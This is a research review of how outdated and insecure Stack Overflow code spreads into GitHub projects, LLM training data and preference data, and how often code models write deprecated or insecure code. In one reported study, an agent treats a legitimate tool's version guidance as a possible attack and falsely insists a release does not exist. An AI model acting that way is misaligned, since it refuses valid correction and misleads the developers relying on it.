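When someone repairs an answer, the programs that already contain the old code do not change. Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, looked for such outdated code in 11,479 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and develop software. They took 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript, each at least ten lines long and edited at least once, and searched the projects for matches with every version.

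Many pieces of code matched several snippets, so the researchers had to choose the most likely source. They used rules such as preferring answers over questions and popular posts over unpopular ones. They tested the rules on 315 pieces of code whose authors had named the Stack Overflow post they came from. The rules picked the right post in 304 cases (96.5%).

The search found 4,755 snippet versions in 2,824 projects. Just over half of the versions, 2,405, were outdated, meaning that Stack Overflow had a later version, and 2,109 projects contained at least one outdated snippet. In *Outdated code snippets from Stack Overflow jeopardise software security*, a press release from the researchers' institute, Koltermann (2024) summarizes this as every second reused snippet being outdated. But the study left out snippets that nobody had ever edited, which cannot be outdated in this sense, so the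 share among all reused snippets must be lower. Koltermann also reports that the researchers found no evidence of projects adopting later versions from the site.

Most edits have nothing to do with security. To find the ones that did, Jallow and colleagues searched comments and edit messages for keywords and confirmed the results by hand. In 43 projects, they found 26 outdated versions with a known vulnerability that someone had since fixed on Stack Overflow. Other programmers had copied these projects an average of 1,085 times each. There are probably more such projects, because the search missed fixes that nobody had written about in the comments or edit messages.

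One of the 26 came from an answer on handling XML, a format for structured data. Its author posted it in August 2009, and someone edited the code in February 2011. By January 2012 the same code was in Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program. Almost ten years after the 2011 edit, a commenter pointed out that an attacker could use a specially written XML file to extract confidential data. An edit in March 2021 fixed the answer, but the old code was still in Lucene-Solr when the researchers looked.

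That delay was unusually long, but long delays were common. Across the 43 projects, an average of 1,060 days passed between a project adopting the code and someone posting a warning on Stack Overflow, and the fix took another 296 days. A programmer who checked the comments on the day of copying would usually have found no warning. Language models also train on public GitHub code, so a model can learn the old version there even if its developer uses an up-to-date copy of Stack Overflow.

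### What the site changed

Stack Overflow launched its Outdated Answers project in February 2021. In the announcement, it reported that 13.8% of surveyed users named answer quality as one of their main frustrations with the site. In a later update, Stack Overflow (2021) acknowledged that users did not want outdated answers deleted, which makes sense given how many still work with older software. It decided to change the position of accepted answers first.

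In September 2021, the site began sorting answers by score alone, according to a staff post on Meta Stack Exchange. Until then, the accepted answer had always appeared first. Users had been asking for this since 2013. The company later said it had seen "great benefit" from the change but gave no figure with that claim.

Sorting by score also favours old answers, since ten years of upvotes can keep one above a better answer that is a few months old. In June 2022, Stack Overflow (2022) introduced Trending sort, in which a vote loses half its value each year:

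value of a vote = (1/2)^(age in days ÷ 365)

One upvote from a month ago counts as 0.94, more than the combined 0.88 for 900 upvotes from ten years ago. An old answer can still stay on top if people keep voting for it.

Before testing this formula, Stack Overflow estimated its effect on questions with more than one answer and some recent voting. The formula would have changed the top answer on 7.5% of them, and the new top answers would have been 341 days newer on average, a small gain on a site where many answers are over ten years old. The company then compared four formulas in a live experiment and chose this one. Stack Overflow said it had "positively impacted how users copied and voted on answers", though the launch post includes no numbers. Some users objected that recent votes do not make an answer up to date, since people also upvote new answers that repeat old ones.

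Trending sort is optional, and the default order is still by score. At launch, the site did not show the weighted scores on the page or provide them through its API, so software reading an answer would get only the ordinary score. Neither change altered the text of any answer. The changes help people who read several answers on the page, but not those who already have the code.

### Fewer people to make corrections

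Activity on the site has since collapsed. By Cornelißen's count, new questions are down more than 99% from their 2014 peak. For some languages the decline began long before ChatGPT. Jallow and Bugiel found that new Java and JavaScript snippets peaked between 2013 and 2018 and then declined, while C and C++ stayed fairly steady at a lower level. Their data on edits end in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how far corrections have fallen since.

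Readers probably point out outdated answers much less often now. In Zhang and colleagues' study, newcomers to the discussion were the largest group of people who pointed out obsolete answers, but a programmer who gets the advice from a model may never open the page. That programmer may discover that the code no longer works, but has no comment box under the original answer for reporting it. Trending sort also needs recent votes, and without them it uses the ordinary score.

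Jallow and Bugiel, however, found that the share of comments concerning security rose steadily up to 2022, and they suggest that users were still working to improve old posts while simple questions moved to AI tools. But the share can rise even if the number of comments falls. Fewer new answers also means fewer that are already obsolete when posted. The tens of millions of existing answers will still go out of date as libraries and languages change, and most of the corrections they need would have to come from people who no longer visit.

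## What training datasets take from question-and-answer sites

Developers who publish their training recipes usually keep the text of community answers but only some of the dates, scores, comments and edits stored with them in the data dump. None of the four recipes below describes a check for insecure code or outdated advice.

### Four published recipes

The Common Pile is a collection of openly licensed text from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes its Stack Exchange portion. Each document is a question followed by its answers, with the accepted answer first and the others in order of their votes on the day of the data dump. Comments are included, but developers building a dataset from the collection can leave them out.

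The order of the answers probably matters because pretraining trains a model to predict each piece of text from everything before it. The first answer is therefore the only one the model learns to predict from the question alone. A user's question to the finished model also comes without an earlier answer, so putting the accepted answer first should give it extra influence, although this is an inference from the training method and not a measured effect. This order would not favour safe code, since Chen and colleagues found that accepted Java answers were insecure as often as the others.

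EleutherAI wants developers to reuse its datasets for years, because models are easier to compare when they have trained on the same text. But the answers in those datasets stay as they were on the day of the dump, without later corrections.

StarCoder2 is a family of three code-writing models from BigCode, an open research collaboration. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that they started from the dump of September 14, 2023 and removed questions with fewer than three answers. Many of the remaining answers did not match their questions, which they attributed to formatting errors in the dump. They used an existing language model, Llama 2, to rate 20,000 question-answer pairs and took the 10,000 best as examples of good matches. They paired the other 10,000 answers with random questions to create examples of bad matches. They then trained a classifier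 on both sets and removed every question whose answers matched it poorly on average. This left 11.4 million questions and just over 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The filter tests whether answers belong to their question. An answer that runs `ping` with `shell=True` is on topic for a question about running `ping`, so it would pass. The filter also averages over all the answers to a question, so it cannot remove individual bad answers. Requiring three answers probably overrepresents older questions, which have had more time to receive answers.

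Lozhkov and colleagues kept the votes. They put the answers in random order and printed the score after each one, with a note if the asker had selected it. Their format omits dates and comments. Because the score comes after the answer, a model that reads from left to right can learn to predict an answer's score but cannot use the score to predict the answer's text.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan*, used votes to select answers for a model built at Renmin University of China. For each question, they took the five highest-scoring answers with a score of at least four. They treated an accepted answer as having an infinite score, which put it first. Before choosing the threshold, they read random answers at each score level to see whether the score reflected quality. They describe the score as running from 0 to 10, but Stack Exchange scores have no upper limit and can be negative.

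A threshold of four is unlikely to remove insecure code at a much higher rate than secure code, because the audits found little link between an answer's score and its security. It also disadvantages recent answers, which have had less time to collect votes. A new correction may score below four when the dump is made, while the outdated answer it corrects scores far higher.

The most recent of the four models, daVinci-LLM, uses a ready-made Stack Exchange dataset called TxT360-Stack-Exchange, with about 20 billion tokens from 364 communities (Qin, Liu and colleagues, *DAVINCI-LLM*, 2026). The dataset's creators rebuilt each discussion with its comments, so a warning below an answer can stay close to the code. Qin and colleagues grade all their sources from 0 to 9 by how much processing they have had. The Stack Exchange data has grade 2, the lowest of any source they used, which means it had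 been cleaned only by fixed rules, such as rules against duplicates and garbled text. The code they collected from GitHub themselves had to come from projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and pass a quality filter based on a trained model.

| | Common Pile | StarCoder2 | YuLan | daVinci-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Not mentioned | Dropped | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
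| Score | Sets the order | Printed after each answer | Selects and orders answers | Not mentioned |
| Acceptance | Puts the answer first | Printed after the answer | Puts the answer first | Not mentioned |
| Comments | Kept, but removable | Dropped | Not mentioned | Kept |
| Earlier versions of the answer | Not mentioned | Dropped | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Filter for security or age | None described | None described | None described | None described |

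Community answers are a small part of these datasets. They make up about 1.1% of the distinct tokens used to train the largest StarCoder2 model, and Stack Exchange makes up about 0.3% of the daVinci-LLM pool. In YuLan, Stack Exchange and a Chinese question-and-answer site together account for 1.5%. Community answers may have more influence than their small share of the data would imply, because they pair a question with a working reply, as in a chatbot conversation. The StarCoder2 models were also trained on about five passes through their data.

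### Votes as a training signal

Developers can also use community answers as preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Votes on Stack Exchange supply millions of these comparisons for free, whereas paying people to make them is expensive.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used these votes to train preference models. A preference model reads a question and an answer and produces a number for how good the answer is. They first gave every answer a score:

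score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if accepted

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1, so "upvotes" must mean upvotes minus downvotes. For each question, they picked two answers with different scores and marked the higher-scoring one as better, skipping questions that had no such pair. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

Suppose a question about running `ping` from Python has two answers. The first, from 2010, uses `shell=True`. The asker accepted it, and it has 1,023 votes. The second, from 2020, passes the command safely as a list and has 31 votes.

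- 2010 answer: log₂(1,024) + 1 = 10 + 1 = 11
- 2020 answer: log₂(32) = 5

The pair enters the training data with the insecure answer marked as better. The newer answer would need a score of 12, which takes 2,896 votes, to reverse the label. The rule does not account for the answers' dates or for any comments that warn about command injection.

The logarithm shrinks a lead of nearly a thousand votes to a few points, but this does little to help newer answers because the label depends only on which score is higher, and more votes never lower a score. The logarithm and the rounding determine which answers tie, and they make acceptance worth about as much as doubling the votes. Among answers with few votes, one vote can decide the label, since an answer with one upvote scores 1 and an answer with none scores 0.

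A preference model learns from each pair by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it did. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, give the usual formula:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here r is the score the model gives an answer, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If both `ping` answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the safe answer scores three points higher, the loss is 3.05, and if the insecure answer does, the loss is 0.05. Training changes the model to lower the loss, so this pair pushes it towards scoring the insecure answer higher.

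Two of Askell and colleagues' choices could strengthen this effect. They labeled the answers in each comparison separately as "good" or "bad", so the model would learn that the safe `ping` answer is bad, when it was only less popular. They also trained the model to predict the text of the answer labeled "good". Both choices improved results when they later fine-tuned the models on other tasks. The separate labels raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average when only 500 pairs were available for fine-tuning. Those tasks covered summaries, ethical judgements and common-sense endings to short texts, and none tested code security.

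Votes contain useful information, because code that fails to run tends to get few of them. But they are a weak guide even to relevance. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports "several obvious problems" with a preference model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes. For example, the model rated irrelevant answers to related questions above model-written answers supported by relevant evidence. One likely reason is that nearly all the answers posted to a question are on topic, so a model trained on their votes rarely learns to recognize an irrelevant answer.

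In 2025, Xu and Zubiaga applied this method to more than 10 million question-answer pairs from Stack Overflow, which they filtered much as Askell and colleagues had done. They trained a preference model on the votes and acceptance marks, then used its ratings as the reward for a second model that writes answers, so voters' preferences directly affected what the second model wrote. Its answers became more detailed but also longer and more repetitive. The study examined whether software can recognize machine-written text and did not look at security.

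Some newer preference data does not depend on votes. The training pairs for *RightDiff* (2026), a model that judges other models' answers, come from four public collections. In one, professional annotators compared the answers and explained their choices. Another pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberately inserted bugs, so the label depends on whether the code is correct. The largest developers rarely publish their preference data, but if they have also moved away from votes, votes now matter less than they did in 2021.

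### A rough estimate of exposure

Lozhkov and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how many insecure answers the StarCoder2 models trained on. The first difficulty is that they do not give the number of answers. It seems unlikely that each of the 11.4 million questions had at least three, which would make at least 34.2 million answers. The whole site has about 24 million questions and 35.8 million answers, so at most 1.6 million answers would be left for the other 12.6 million questions, which seems far too few.

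The filter may have counted the question as one of the three posts. Each question would then have at least two answers, for a minimum of 22.8 million, which leaves a more plausible 13 million for the rest of the site. The estimate below uses 22.8 million as the low figure and the site's total number of answers as the high one.

For the share of insecure answers, it uses the original audits of general code, which found weaknesses in 1.8% of C and C++ snippets and 7.1% of Python answers:

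| | 22.8 million answers | 35.8 million answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8% insecure | 410,000 | 640,000 |
| 7.1% insecure | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |

The range is therefore about 400,000 to 2.5 million insecure answers. Using the 45% that Chen and colleagues found would raise the top to 16 million, but it covers only Java answers that contain security code, which are a small minority of the site's answers.

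The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Other languages have the same rates as C, C++ and Python. This probably makes the estimate too high, since many answers contain no code at all.
- The C and C++ rate, which counts snippets, also holds for answers. An answer can contain several snippets, so this may make the estimate too low.
- The rates from older snapshots still held in September 2023.
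- Questions with several answers attract insecure code as often as other questions do, and the matching filter removed secure and insecure answers equally.
- The detectors' false alarms roughly cancel out the weaknesses they missed. There is little evidence for this in either direction.

The number of obsolete answers can only be estimated as a minimum. Zhang and colleagues searched for complaints that answers were outdated, and their results, adjusted for false alarms, imply that users had called about 0.17% of all answers outdated. At that rate, the StarCoder2 data would contain roughly 40,000 to 60,000 such answers. The true number of obsolete answers is probably much higher, but no audit gives a rate for the whole site.

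Even at the high rate, fewer than one in ten of the answers were flagged as insecure, and the estimate does not measure whether those answers changed what the models write.

### Copied code, web crawls and synthetic text

Code from community answers also reaches models through software projects that copied it. Jallow and colleagues found that these projects often keep old versions of the code, and training datasets built from the projects keep them too.

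Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how much outdated code is in The Stack v2, the collection of GitHub code used to train StarCoder2. They took a random sample of its files and checked whether any project had later replaced that exact version with a newer one. They used World of Code, a research archive that records the successive versions of files in nearly all public projects.

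| | Full version | Smaller, more heavily filtered version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 583 million | 87 million |
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those updated by a bug fix | 17.3% | 14.4% |

Multiplying the last two rows suggests that about 3% of the files in the full version and 1.5% of those in the smaller one had a bug that someone had already fixed. Jahanshahi and Mockus identified the fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions of their changes. When they checked 20 of these changes by hand, three were not clearly bug fixes.

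They also searched the smaller version for fixes that named an entry in CVE, a public list of individual security flaws in real software. They found that 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, lacked such a fix. These files covered 6,947 different flaws. The true number of files must be higher because many programmers fix a security flaw without naming its CVE entry, but known flaws of this kind still seem rare in the dataset.

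Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before Lozhkov and colleagues collected the code. Although they took only the latest version of each project, old files probably got in partly through copying, since the latest version of one project can contain an old file from another. Some projects may also have changed after the archive last visited them.

Removing near-duplicates could make this worse. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped very similar files and kept one from each group, preferring files from projects with more stars and forks and using the date only to break ties. A one-line security fix barely changes a long file, so the repaired and unrepaired versions can end up in the same group, and the unrepaired one stays if it comes from the more popular project. They also scanned the GitHub code, but not the Stack Overflow data, for malware and removed 59,442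 files. But malware scanners look for programs written to do harm, so they would not catch a careless shell call in an ordinary program.

Web crawls are another indirect route. Web pages make up nearly three-quarters of YuLan's training text and more than half of the daVinci-LLM pool. Much of this comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that can include Stack Overflow and sites that republish its answers. Neither team reports how much of its web text comes from these sites. Zhu and colleagues processed some of the archive from files that contain only plain text. Even if an answer's score and date survive in such a file, a model may not be able to connect them to the right answer. Classifiers had rated the web text for daVinci-LLM on educational value, and they could give a clearly explained answer a high rating even if its code is insecure.

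Developers also train models on synthetic data, or text written by language models. The daVinci-LLM pool includes about 171 billion tokens of programming questions and answers that a model wrote from code snippets, more than eight times the size of the Stack Exchange portion. This data was filtered with rules for each programming language, such as a check that Python code has valid syntax. Code with `shell=True` passes that check. If the original code was outdated or insecure, the new text can repeat the fault without the old date or warning comment that might have revealed it.

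A smaller set in the same pool contains science questions, some of which its makers took from question-answer pairs on Stack Overflow. Qin and colleagues had a newer model answer the questions again and kept only the responses that agreed with a reference answer. If the reference was the original community answer, this check would preserve that answer's mistakes.

### Closed models and licensing

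No comparable estimate is possible for most commercial models, because it would require knowing how many answers are in the training data, how they were filtered and how many times the model was trained on them. Baack and colleagues write that "little is known" about the datasets behind the most popular models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They say companies used to disclose more and stopped partly because of copyright lawsuits. According to Qin and colleagues, even companies that let anyone download their models, such as the makers of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, have disclosed only part of what is in the training data.

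Developers that pay Stack Overflow for access could receive every vote, date, comment and edit along with the answers, including corrections that an old dump lacks. But they might not use this information. Lozhkov and colleagues left out the dates and comments, though both were free in the public dump. To find out what a commercial model learned from, an outsider would need to know what Stack Overflow delivered and how the developer turned it into training text.

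The older dumps also remain in circulation despite the paid agreements. Their open licence requires attribution, which is easily lost when people copy code. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 15% of the files in the full version of The Stack v2 appear in more than one project. For two-thirds of these, the dataset lists a different project from the one where the file first appeared. About 2.9 million of the misattributed files came from projects whose licences restrict reuse. Stack Overflow snippets are even harder to trace, because World of Code tracks files between software projects and does not record website posts.

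Authors have little control over old versions of their answers. BigCode let programmers withdraw their code before training StarCoder2, and removed 1,561 projects at the request of 91 users and organizations. It did not apply these requests to the Stack Overflow data.

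## Deprecated and insecure code in model output

In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, the function `torch.gels` finds the best approximate solution to a set of linear equations. PyTorch's maintainers deprecated it in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. An answer from 2020 that recommended replacing `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` would have been right when posted but out of date after June 2021. The public code used to train a model probably contains all three names.

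### How often models write deprecated functions

The example comes from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), the first study to measure how often models complete code with deprecated functions. Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight popular Python libraries. In public code on GitHub, they found 9,022 pieces of code that called one of the deprecated functions and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the line with the call and had seven models supply the next line, using 28,125 prompts per model.

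For each completion, the researchers recorded whether the model had called the deprecated function, its replacement or something else. They left out the "something else" group when they calculated the deprecated usage rate:

deprecated usage rate = deprecated calls ÷ (deprecated calls + replacement calls)

| Model | Completions that used either function | Deprecated usage rate, old code | Deprecated usage rate, current code | Deprecated usage rate, all prompts |
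| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen, smallest | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen, middle | 18.8% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen, largest | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11.0% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The 37.4% for GPT-3.5 is a share of only the completions that used either function, which were 13.2% of the total. The model therefore wrote the deprecated one in about 5% of all its completions (0.132 × 0.374 ≈ 0.049). The later papers *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), on unlearning deprecated functions, and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), on editing them out of a model's stored knowledge, both omit this condition and give 37.4% as the deprecated share of all GPT-3.5's function calls.

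The last column also depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from old code. With equal numbers of old and current prompts, the figure for GPT-3.5 would have been about 49%. The two separate rates are more informative because the mix does not affect them.

### Surrounding code as a cue

The models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time when the preceding code was old, compared with 9% to 18% when it was current. Either way, when a model used the deprecated function or its replacement, it usually made the same choice as the original programmer.

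Sometimes the code above the gap contains an obvious clue. In one prompt, an earlier line checks for PyTorch 1.9.0 or later, and `torch.lstsq` was deprecated in 1.9. Other clues are less direct. Wang and colleagues compared the names of variables and functions in old and current code and found an average overlap of 0.27, where 1 means identical sets of names. They also found that the six downloadable models assigned a higher probability to the deprecated function after old code and to its replacement after current code.

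The models probably relied mostly on the style of the code, though memory may also have played a part. The prompts came from public GitHub projects, and some of the models may have trained on those files, including the missing line. But a model that had memorised most of the files would have used one of the two functions far more often than 9% to 23% of the time.

A programmer who maintains an old program will therefore tend to get old functions from a model. These are sometimes the right functions, since the program may have to run on an old version of a library, but the deprecated usage rate still counts them as faults. The 9% to 18% rate after current code is harder to justify, because the surrounding code suggested using the replacement.

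The rate also varied by library: below about 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn, roughly 50% to 70% for PyTorch, and between 40% and 100% for Transformers, a library for running language models. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to how similar the old and new code look. If a library's maintainers only move a function to a new location, the surrounding code barely changes, so it gives the model few clues about which version to use.

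The mix of prompts probably contributed as well, since 61% of the prompts for Transformers came from old code, compared with only 16% for NumPy. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because old code supplied 45% of the prompts for scikit-learn, where the rate was low, and 14% for SciPy, where the rate was 30% to 50%.

### Tests that name a version

A programmer can also tell the model which version to write for. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) specifies the library version in 328 Python problems covering 26 libraries, and tests the models' code with hidden tests run on that version. The versions were released between 2014 and 2023, and most of the models would have seen them in training. The correct solution may therefore use an old function, and a model that always used the newest one would fail those problems.

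One problem requires a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library, with the smoothing scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, but the `bw` setting was already deprecated, and the test required two newer settings, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

The best models solved about half of the problems, with OpenAI's o1 at 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 48.8%. The failures include ordinary programming mistakes as well as version confusion. Models could fix many of them after seeing an error message. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the error from a separate, visible test, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. Current documentation can also help, but *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it often does not lead to working code.

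These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The benefit of running the code is more likely to have lasted, because today's coding agents routinely run what they write.

Running code does not expose every outdated call, however, because many deprecated functions still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) measures this by giving the same solutions a lenient score, which accepts deprecated functions, and a strict score, which does not. On tasks that involved moving code to a different version, the best strict score was 50.0%, and the same method's lenient score was 80.5%. Nearly two-fifths of its working solutions therefore used a deprecated function. An agent that stops when its tests pass would leave those calls in place.

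Deprecated calls also appear in whole applications. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) examined programs made with tools that build software from a description in ordinary language. In projects made with one of these tools, Lovable, a static analyser reported 204 uses of deprecated functions, more than any other type of problem it found. Citing earlier research, the paper suggests that models overrepresent functions that were common in their training data, but it did not examine that data.

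### Coding agents and old package versions

The most recent measurement concerns versions of whole packages. A project that uses someone else's package lists it in a file, usually with its version. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks that required such a package but didn't name one. One was to set up a Python project for heavy calculations with arrays and matrices. Each agent attempted every task three times.

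Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, listed an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs that counted (29%). OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 54 of 139 (39%). A version counted as outdated if it ruled out the latest release as of October 2, 2026.

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project, accounts for most of these cases. Both agents listed outdated versions in all 30 of their runs there. For instance, they wrote version 4 of a common component when version 7.0.1 was available. GitHub Actions has no command for adding the latest version, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory. Without these runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

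Neither agent listed an outdated version for npm or PyPI, the main package collections for JavaScript and Python, where they mostly used commands that fetch the newest release. With Maven, a build tool for Java, the result depended on whether the agent looked the version up. Opus checked the official list in 24 of 30 runs and had six outdated versions, while DeepSeek checked it in 14 runs and had 19 outdated versions.

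The agents chose some old versions deliberately. For example, both used an old release of the programming language Kotlin for a project that had to run on an old version of Java. In other cases, DeepSeek relied on its memory over newer information. The researchers built a tool that blocks outdated versions and tells the agent which version to use. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs with this tool, DeepSeek flagged the tool's message as a possible attack, and in one it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". Even so, most runs in which the tool blocked a version ended with the latest release.

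An outdated version can still be secure if maintainers are fixing it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) looked for versions with known vulnerabilities in changes that agents and people proposed to software projects. Of the package versions that agents introduced, 924 of 37,574 (2.5%) were vulnerable, compared with 659 of 40,110 (1.6%) for people. Fixing the vulnerable versions required moving to a new major version, which can break existing code, in 37% of cases for agents and 13% for people. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of projects, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to outdated memory.

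### Security of model code and community answers

In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) compared model code directly with Stack Overflow answers on 31 programming tasks. Nearly all the tasks were security-sensitive, such as storing passwords and handling uploaded files. The samples were 117 snippets from answers with positive scores and 411 programs from nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Rashidi used text searches to look for secure and insecure patterns in each sample.

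Each sample's security score is the share of the secure patterns it contained minus the share of the insecure ones, so it can range from −1 to 1. The average was 0.40 for the models and 0.12 for Stack Overflow. The individual patterns show a more mixed picture:

| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong function for storing passwords | 17% | 100% |
| Weak function for storing passwords | 17% | 0% |
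| User input joined into a database query | 12% | 0% |
| Signature of a login token checked | 65% | 95% |
| `shell=True` | 14% | 42% |
| Secret value written into the code | 0% | 36% |
| Access allowed from any website | 25% | 32% |

The models did best when a well-known library function solved the problem, and worse when they had to anticipate a danger the request had not mentioned, such as a user entering the address of a private internal server.

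The models also tended to write complete programs, with an average sample of 50 lines compared with 14 for Stack Overflow. They filled in a made-up password or key where a short answer would leave a gap. A programmer who forgets to replace it will ship a program with a secret that anyone can read in the code.

Rashidi writes in the text that human answers allowed access from any website more often than model answers did, but the results table shows the opposite. The study's example of a human answer that allows this has a score of 375. The model code printed for contrast also allows access from any website, although it includes a comment recommending a restriction for real use.

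`shell=True` appeared in one of seven human snippets and five of twelve model samples. If people and models used the setting equally often, the human snippets would contain no more than one of the six cases about 24% of the time by chance, so this is too little evidence to say that models use it more. Models seem able to write the safe version even though they sometimes use `shell=True`. When Rashidi gave seven models a Python program with this flaw and asked them to fix it, six succeeded.

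The overall averages need similar caution. About ten of the 31 tasks had no human snippets, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. A 14-line snippet also has less room than a complete program for every recommended safeguard. The human figures for password storage come from six snippets, and at least four of these contained neither a strong function nor a weak one, so they may have been written for a slightly different question.

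Despite these problems, the comparison gives some evidence that models do not repeat the site's faults at the same rate. All 41 model samples for password storage used a strong function. Rashidi attributes this to the models having learned from newer guidance, while high-scoring answers can be many years old, but the study did not test this explanation.

### Code from real ChatGPT conversations

Researchers usually write the requests in such experiments themselves, but Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, used a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Of these, 82,843 contained code generated by several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers searched the code for insecure patterns with OpenGrep, a static analyser.

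The rates varied widely by type of code:

- **Hashing and encryption.** The analyser flagged 54 of 264 conversations (20%), mostly for the old functions MD5 and SHA-1.
- **Database queries.** It flagged 61 of 970 conversations. That is 6.3%, although the paper gives 3.9%.
- **Random numbers.** After a manual check, the researchers found 17 cases among 3,032 conversations (0.6%) where code needed unpredictable numbers for security and did not get them.
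- **C and C++.** About 15% of the conversations with code in these languages used at least one function that can write or read outside its allotted memory, or is easy to misuse in other ways.

A flag in these results often means only that the code contained a risky function, and a careful programmer can use several of the flagged C functions safely. The C and C++ figure is about eight times the 1.8% that Zhang and colleagues reported for Stack Overflow snippets. But they used a different analyser that looked for different problems, so the difference does not show that ChatGPT's C code was worse than Stack Overflow's.

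The Java results are more reliable because people read the code. The researchers found 30 snippets that rebuilt objects from stored data, which can let an attacker run code if the data comes from an outside source. None contained security checks, and ChatGPT did not mention the risk in any of the conversations.

### Whether models warn about insecure code

Stack Overflow users may object to insecure code even when nobody asked about security. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do the same. They put 300 Stack Overflow questions to Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Each question contained insecure Python or JavaScript code but did not mention security.

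One programmer asked why stray characters appeared at the end of web addresses. The code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check of a website's certificate, with much the same effect as the empty TrustManager in Android apps. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled certificate check.

Half of the questions had a Stack Overflow answer or comment warning about the flaw. The other half had none, and the researchers also rewrote the code in those questions so that models would be less likely to recognise it.

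| Questions on which the model gave a warning | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone had warned on Stack Overflow | 42 of 150 (28%) | 33 of 150 (22%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Nobody had warned, code rewritten | 19 of 150 (13%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |

In the study, the models' warnings explained the cause of the problem in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 82% for human warnings. The models' warnings were also more likely to describe a possible attack and a fix. The study cannot show whether people or models warn more often, because it selected questions based on whether people had given a warning.

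Many of the human warnings were comments, which have to be short, so it is not surprising that they contained less explanation. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the human figure covers all 150 questions in the first half, while each model's figure covers only the flaws it detected, which may have been easier to explain.

On average, the models warned of 30% of the flaws that people had pointed out and 14% of the others. Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models had seen, during training, the discussions that contained people's warnings. If so, community comments improved what the models wrote.

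But the two halves differ in other ways. The flaws that people noticed may have been more obvious, and rewriting the code in the second half may have made its flaws harder to spot. The models warned about hard-coded passwords and keys at nearly the same rate in both halves (30% and 29%), though the second figure is based on only seven questions. The researchers could have separated these explanations by also rewriting the questions in the first half and checking whether warnings became rarer.

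In many cases, the models gave no warning because the prompt had not asked them to consider security. The researchers took 50 questions on which no model had given a warning and added "Address security vulnerabilities" to each. GPT-4 then warned about 19 of the 25 flaws that people had pointed out, but only 6 of the 25 that they had not. When the researchers added a static analyser's findings instead, GPT-4 dealt with 24 of the first group and 20 of the second. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may warn more readily.

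### Tracing a fault to its source

As with `shell=True`, a faulty pattern in a model's output usually has several possible sources. Wang and colleagues attribute deprecated functions to training data but did not inspect any. The training data for GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama is not public, so the researchers used their counts of old and new functions on GitHub as a rough substitute. Their prompts also came from GitHub. Their results therefore fit the view that models learn old functions from software projects, but do not measure how much community answers contribute.

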